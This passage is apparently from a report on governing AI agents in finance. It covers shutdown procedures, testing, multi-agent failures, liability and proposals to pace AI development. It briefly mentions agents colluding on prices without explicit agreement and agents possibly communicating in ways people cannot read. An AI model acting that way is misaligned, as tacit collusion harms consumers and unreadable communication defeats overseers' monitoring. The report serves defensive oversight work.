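To stop the agent, the team cancels its credentials at the bank, a step it rehearses every three months. Any subagents must stop too, which Reid and colleagues call recursive shutdown. They recommend giving each agent a time limit in case the signal to stop never reaches it. When the company retires the agent, the team cancels its credentials for good, confirms that the bank refuses a test payment, archives the logs and erases the agent's memory. Existing tools support all of this inside the company, but they can't undo what a supplier's agent has already done in response to a message.

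### Tests whose results carry over

Researchers need to compare test results with failure rates in later use to find out which tests predict real use. METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, while OpenAI and Google have published data on how models perform in their own employees' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence. At an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of how long a task models could complete were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures from another index of capability, so the ratios are rough. But even a gap a tenth as large would mislead a buyer who relied on the benchmark.

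Teams also need better methods for retesting an agent after its model changes. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing an agent with its own earlier behaviour and regularly updating the tests to match current conditions, but a team can't work out from this how much of a 12-month record to keep. Developers could help by running the old and new models on the same realistic tasks and publishing how often the new model failed where the old one succeeded.

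### When agents belong to different organisations

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute sort systems of agents by the rules the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may accept shared rules, as in an online marketplace, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common rules. A company can move from one situation to another without noticing. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer its emails, the invoice agent becomes part of a larger system that nobody has tested.

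Such a system can fail even if no agent is faulty. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. The order is correctly formatted, so an automatic format check would find nothing wrong.

Agents could also raise prices together without agreeing to. The report cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by about 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Agents built on language models, which the stations did not use, have behaved similarly in simulations.

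The report's remedies include shared definitions, a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final, and signed logs that companies can combine after a failure. All of them need the other side's cooperation. On the open internet, no widely trusted body issues identities to agents, and there is no way to halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. An operator that tried to halt one might not have legal protection.

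The report also calls for shared environments where companies with competing interests can test their agents together. The British research funder ARIA is among those working on this. The need is not yet urgent for most companies. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents to each other by design, but they argue for building the infrastructure now because it will be much harder to add once large numbers of agents depend on something else.

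### Incident counts, outside access and liability

Researchers still lack incident counts for each version of an agent, along with the number of times that version was run. NIST is working on ways to share incidents, and several public databases collect them. Reid and colleagues say there is still no collection of the subtler failures that companies discover internally.

Outside evaluators need enough access to check what developers report. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public version was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.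 Finance teams would benefit most if such evaluators could publish agents' failure rates without the developer's permission.

Liability is the least settled of these needs. The law has to determine who pays when an agent causes a loss and every party took reasonable care. Reid and colleagues leave this to legal scholars and regulators, but point out that some harms result from many reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor to sue. Reed and colleagues are among those working on the legal questions. Until the law is clearer, the finance director can write liability, cancellation periods and a dispute procedure into the company's contracts.

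### The case for ordinary discipline

Many security engineers believe that ordinary security and engineering, properly applied, would control most of the risk from AI agents. The invoice plan supports them, because nearly all its controls are older than AI agents. The controls are also outside the model, so they keep working when the developer replaces it. Reid and colleagues partly agree. Organisations already manage imperfect people by limiting permissions, keeping audit trails, checking suppliers and making sure that nobody can both request and approve a payment, and they can extend these methods to agents. On this view, the main problem is too little effort, and a search for new methods could become an excuse for neglecting the old ones.

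The best evidence for this position would be a comparison between companies that apply all the old methods and similar companies that don't. The engineers would be largely right if the first group had far fewer incidents, even with general assistants, and wrong if companies that had carefully applied every method still had frequent serious incidents. Sanmi Koyejo pointed out that nobody has yet made such a comparison on a large scale.

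### The case for a new discipline

Others argue that agents break some assumptions behind the old methods. Reid and colleagues point to flaws that agents share, failures that appear only in groups, and failures that can spread among agents before a person can react. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent, and agents may come to communicate in ways that people can't read.

General assistants are also hard to approve. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe. One alternative is to assess each of the agent's plans instead of the agent. Another is to treat the agent like an apprentice who earns trust over time, as with the invoice agent, whose ceiling rises. The comparison is imperfect because an employer can hold an apprentice to account but not an agent.

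Some of this discipline may already exist outside software security. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too far, and Reid and colleagues propose something similar for agents.

This position would be better supported if systems failed seriously even though every agent had passed its own tests and stayed within the correct permissions. The evidence would be stronger still if testing the agents together predicted those failures and testing them singly did not.

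### Can practice mature at this pace?

A third position is that neither approach can mature while AI capabilities grow this fast. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, they would grow about 18-fold in the 15 months that the invoice agent needs to earn its €5,000 ceiling.

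The growth rate of AI time horizons seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Fithian (2026) also shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

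Models also lag at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. A time horizon measures what a model can do, not how often it causes harm.

A company can avoid some of the problem by keeping an old model while it collects evidence. But developers eventually withdraw old models, and forgers can start using new ones immediately. Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI's own contribution to research.

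Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, he outlined five elements of a law for frontier developers:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit on using AI to improve AI
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole

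The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. These waits restrict how a developer builds its next model but not when it sells the current one, so a finance team would gain time only if new models then arrived less often.

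David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Anthropic could benefit from this because a large company can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a small rival can. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation. Other major developers backed his September call, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, but the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

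Sacks's objection is a good reason for people outside the leading companies to write the rules, and for the rules to spare small developers. It does not answer the argument that safety evidence goes out of date too quickly. Researchers could test that argument by running the same agent with a series of models. If the agent's failure rate with one model usually predicted its rate with the next, companies could build up evidence despite rapid progress. If the rate changed unpredictably with each release, or new kinds of failure appeared faster than people could write tests for them, the case for slowing down would be much stronger.
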